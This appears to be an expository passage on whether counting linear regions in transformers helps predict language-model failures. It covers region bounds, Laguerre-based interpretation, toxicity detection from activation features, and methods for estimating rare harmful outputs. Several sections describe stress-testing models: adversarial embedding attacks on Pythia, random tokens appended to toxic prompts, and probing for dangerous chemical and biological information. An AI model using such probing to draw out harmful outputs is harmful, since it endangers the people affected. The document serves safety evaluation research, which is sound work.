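Region counting only partly carries over to language models. Most language models are transformers, and a standard transformer has no exact linear regions because several of its components are smooth or curved. Researchers can still define regions for simplified transformers, or record on/off patterns in part of a trained one. Nobody has shown that the number of regions predicts where a language model will fail, and recent methods for estimating rare failures don't use regions.

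### Why a transformer has no exact regions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately.

For the current token, attention computes a query vector q. For every token it can draw on, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. Leaving out a scaling constant, its output is

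Σ exp(q·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(q·kⱼ)

which is a weighted average of the values. This way of setting the weights is called softmax. With two tokens whose keys are 1 and −1 and whose values are 1 and 0, the output is 1/(1 + exp(−2q)), an S-shaped curve with no straight piece anywhere.

Normalization layers cause a similar problem, because they divide each token's vector by a measure of its own size. Many language models also use smooth activation functions. A common one, SwiGLU, multiplies a smooth gate by a second weighted sum. Even with a ReLU gate, the output would generally be quadratic wherever the gate is on, because it would be the product of two affine functions.

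### How researchers get regions back

One substitute replaces softmax with a hard maximum, so that attention copies the value of the token with the highest score q·kⱼ. The queries that select a given token form a convex set, and N tokens make at most N such sets. In the two-token example, the output jumps from 0 to 1 as q goes from negative to positive, whereas a ReLU network's output is always continuous.

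Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, prove that the hard maximum is accurate when one token clearly wins. If its score leads all the others by at least δ, the softmax output differs from the winner's value by at most

D × (N − 1) × exp(−δ)

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other. With 1,000 tokens and a lead of 10, the error is at most 4.5% of D. With a lead of 3, the winner may receive only 2% of the weight, so copying its value can be badly wrong.

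Another option is to hold the attention weights fixed, which makes attention a linear function of the values. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, start with a one-token prompt, where the attention weight is fixed because the token can attend only to itself. With ReLUs and no normalization, the network is then piecewise affine. For longer prompts, they treat the influence of the other tokens as a shift that can move a token's vector into a different region.

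They replace smooth activation functions with small ReLU networks that keep the model's output within ε of the original on a chosen dataset. A closer match generally needs more affine pieces, so the number of regions would depend on ε as well as on the model.

The third substitute records only which feedforward units are on, based on the sign of each unit's input. This works in any trained transformer, but the pattern no longer determines an affine function. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, point out that the feedforward layers of current language models often have no biases. Every boundary in such a layer passes through the origin, so dividing a vector by its length can't move it across a boundary.

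### Bounds for idealized transformers

Two theoretical papers from 2026 give region bounds for transformers. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, ask which piecewise affine functions a transformer architecture can approximate as closely as we like on any bounded set of inputs. They then credit the architecture with the regions of those functions. For T tokens with n input numbers and m output numbers each, and D layers, they prove that

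regions ≥ [(mT/q)(T − 1) + 1]^(q(⌊D/3⌋ − 1)) × Σ C(mT, j)(T − 1)^j

where the sum runs from j = 0 to q. Here q can be any positive whole number up to the smaller of nT and mT/2 for which mT/q is even. With four tokens, one number per token and q = 2, the bound is 67 for three layers, 3,283 for six and 7,882,483 for twelve. Every three extra layers multiply it by 49, so it grows exponentially with depth, as the maximum for ReLU networks does.

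The construction has ReLU feedforward layers and no normalization, and its softmax must become sharper as the approximation improves. It needs (T + 1)Tm attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. That is 20 heads for four tokens but more than a million for 1,000, far more than real models have.

Su and Liu instead count regions directly, in what they call the tropical limit, where softmax becomes a hard maximum. They also leave out normalization, use ReLUs, hold the keys fixed and let a single token's vector vary. For N tokens, H heads per layer, vectors of length d and L layers, the largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

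N^(L × min(H, d − 1))

as N increases and the other numbers stay fixed. Each head selects one of N tokens, so H heads can make up to N^H combined selections, and every layer can multiply the count again. With one layer, eight heads and vectors of length 512, doubling the number of tokens multiplies this maximum by about 256.

The upper bound assumes that no layer maps a whole region onto a later boundary. For the lower bound, Su and Liu choose weights that fold the space repeatedly, much like the folding construction for ReLU networks.

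Fixing the keys is fairly natural if only the last token changes, because earlier tokens in most language models can't attend to it, though the last token's own key would still change. If the whole prompt varies, both q and the keys depend on it, so their products are quadratic and the boundaries curve even with a hard maximum.

Both papers are about the maximum number of regions that any choice of weights can produce. For ReLU networks, that maximum can be thousands of times the typical count, and neither paper estimates the number of regions in a transformer with random or trained weights.

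### Measurements on trained models

Ma and Wolfinger did test their geometry on trained models, but they used it to interpret the models rather than to count regions. A language model's last step gives each token j in its vocabulary a score wⱼ·z + bⱼ, where z is the final vector. They divide the space of final vectors into cells according to which token has the highest score. This is a Laguerre diagram, a partition by weighted distance, because

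‖z − wⱼ/2‖² − (bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖²/4) = ‖z‖² − (wⱼ·z + bⱼ),

so the token with the smallest weighted distance on the left is also the one with the highest score. These cells are decision regions, not linear regions, and there are at most as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

To interpret a vector from a middle layer, they pass it through the remaining layers with attention to other tokens switched off, and see which cell it reaches. One of their prompts describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city contains the Louvre. On prompts like this, the small model Phi-2 almost never answered "Paris". Reading layer 20 with their method gave "Paris" 56% of the time, and an earlier method called Patchscopes gave it 55% of the time. When the correct answer was "Berlin", their method gave it 49% of the time and Patchscopes 13%.

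Fahradyan and colleagues counted the region boundaries created by feedforward layers near token embeddings in Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from throughout training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the count fell during training while the model became more resistant to small changes in the embeddings. This happened relatively earlier in training than in small networks, possibly because Pythia had far more training data.

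They also repeated their zeroing experiment on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, removing its six largest activations. The boundary count rose from 2,483 to 3,256, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. But accuracy also fell, from 41% to 21%, so damage to the model could explain the change, as in the smaller models. Even the intact model changed 93% of its predictions under attack, so a decline in boundaries during training does not by itself make a model robust.

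Balestriero and colleagues link regions to harmful outputs less directly. They measure how many tokens substantially influence attention, and prove an upper bound on the number of feedforward regions that attention can reach. This bound grows exponentially with the number of influential tokens. *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar exponential growth in networks with one hidden layer.

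To test the effect on behavior, Balestriero and colleagues added ten random tokens to each of 280 toxic prompts, five times per prompt. Toxic answers became more common as the attention measure rose. But the team did not count the regions these prompts reached, and a change in attention can affect an answer in many other ways.

### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues also used region features to detect toxic text. They computed seven numbers per layer. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of the share of feedforward units that are on. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest boundary. This gives 224 numbers for a model with 32 layers, whatever the length of the text.

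They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers. The table gives the AUROC for telling toxic texts from harmless ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | AUROC | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing toxicity classifier in the comparison | 82.1% | 0.008 s |
| Llama 2 7B, features from three layers | 94.7% | 0.005 s |
| Llama 2 7B, all features | 99.2% | 0.061 s |
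| Mistral 7B, all features | 98.5% | 0.066 s |

The dataset may have made the task easier. Many of its toxic examples were ordinary passages with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place, while the original passages were labeled harmless. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting an abrupt change of topic. Inserting harmless sentences into the original passages would test this. The new classifiers were also trained on this dataset, while the existing ones were ready-made.

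The features also did well on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments without inserted sentences. Their AUROC was 99.9% on the official test, compared with 98.9% for the best entry in the original competition. With a linear classifier and only 10% of the training labels, the features averaged 86.3% on a different test split.

No published work appears to have retested these features on text from new sources. A retest would be useful because *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers using other internal features of a language model to detect malicious prompts relied on clues specific to particular datasets. Their accuracy on datasets left out of training was about 82% overall, but on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it was 43% or 65%, depending on which token the features came from.

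Even if the toxicity result holds up, it concerns the model's input text. A prompt's toxicity doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful, so a tester would still have to check whether the features predict the model's own failures.

### Most regions contain no prompt

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only 100,000 points in embedding space. If a network with one layer of 100 ReLUs takes a single token's embedding as input and has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, those points lie in at most 100,000 of them. Testing every token would then cover every possible input but less than one in 10²⁵ of the regions.

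There are far too many longer prompts to test in this way. For prompts of 20 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, although most are gibberish. The prompts are still separate points, and the regions between them don't affect someone who can only enter text.

Digital images are also discrete, usually with 256 brightness levels per pixel. But changing one pixel by one level barely alters an image, whereas replacing "safe" with "unsafe" can reverse the meaning of a prompt. A 20-token prompt has about two million neighbors that differ in one token. A guarantee for all embeddings within some distance of a tested prompt covers none of these neighbors unless that distance is large enough to reach another token's embedding. The attacks on Pythia moved embeddings to points between tokens, so some of the resulting failures may not correspond to any text.

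### The same prompt can pass and fail

A language model often chooses each token at random, using the probabilities it computes. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a single test passes 99% of the time, but a million uses would produce about 10,000 harmful answers. Processing the prompt produces the same activation patterns every time, so those patterns can't show which answers will be harmful.

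The model then runs again on the text so far to choose each next token. A 500-token answer takes about 500 runs, and one early choice can change the input to every later run. An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, may also read web pages or program outputs that the tester never saw. The tester can still treat each complete conversation or task as one test and apply the 3/n limit on the failure rate, if the tests are independent and represent actual use.

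### Estimating rare behavior without regions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by estimating the probability p that a prompt produces a certain behavior. Some prompts may have a much higher p than others even when no test has produced the behavior. The researchers convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to make forecasts for larger numbers of prompts.

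For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0045%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.67%. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls from 10 to 5. If the trend follows a straight line, −log p halves with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should have a p of about 8%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 29%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of other wordings. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the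 same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a fixed prompt leads to harmful answers. It alters the model's internal activations to make such answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to match the original model. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful answer.

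In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of extreme answers using only the model's outputs. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers to prompts that a fixed procedure generates from random numbers. Their method finds the prompts with the most extreme answers, searches for similar prompts whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of two rounds keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the final group exceeds the chosen limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, and applied the method to ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

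None of these three methods uses linear regions or activation patterns of the tested model. Eshra and colleagues do use convex cells, but these divide the space of random numbers that generate the prompts. Each cell corresponds to one sequence of tokens, and the probability of landing in it is the probability of testing that sequence. The cells depend on a second language model that helps generate the prompts. Because changing that model changes the estimate, Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimate as the rate of failures in actual use.
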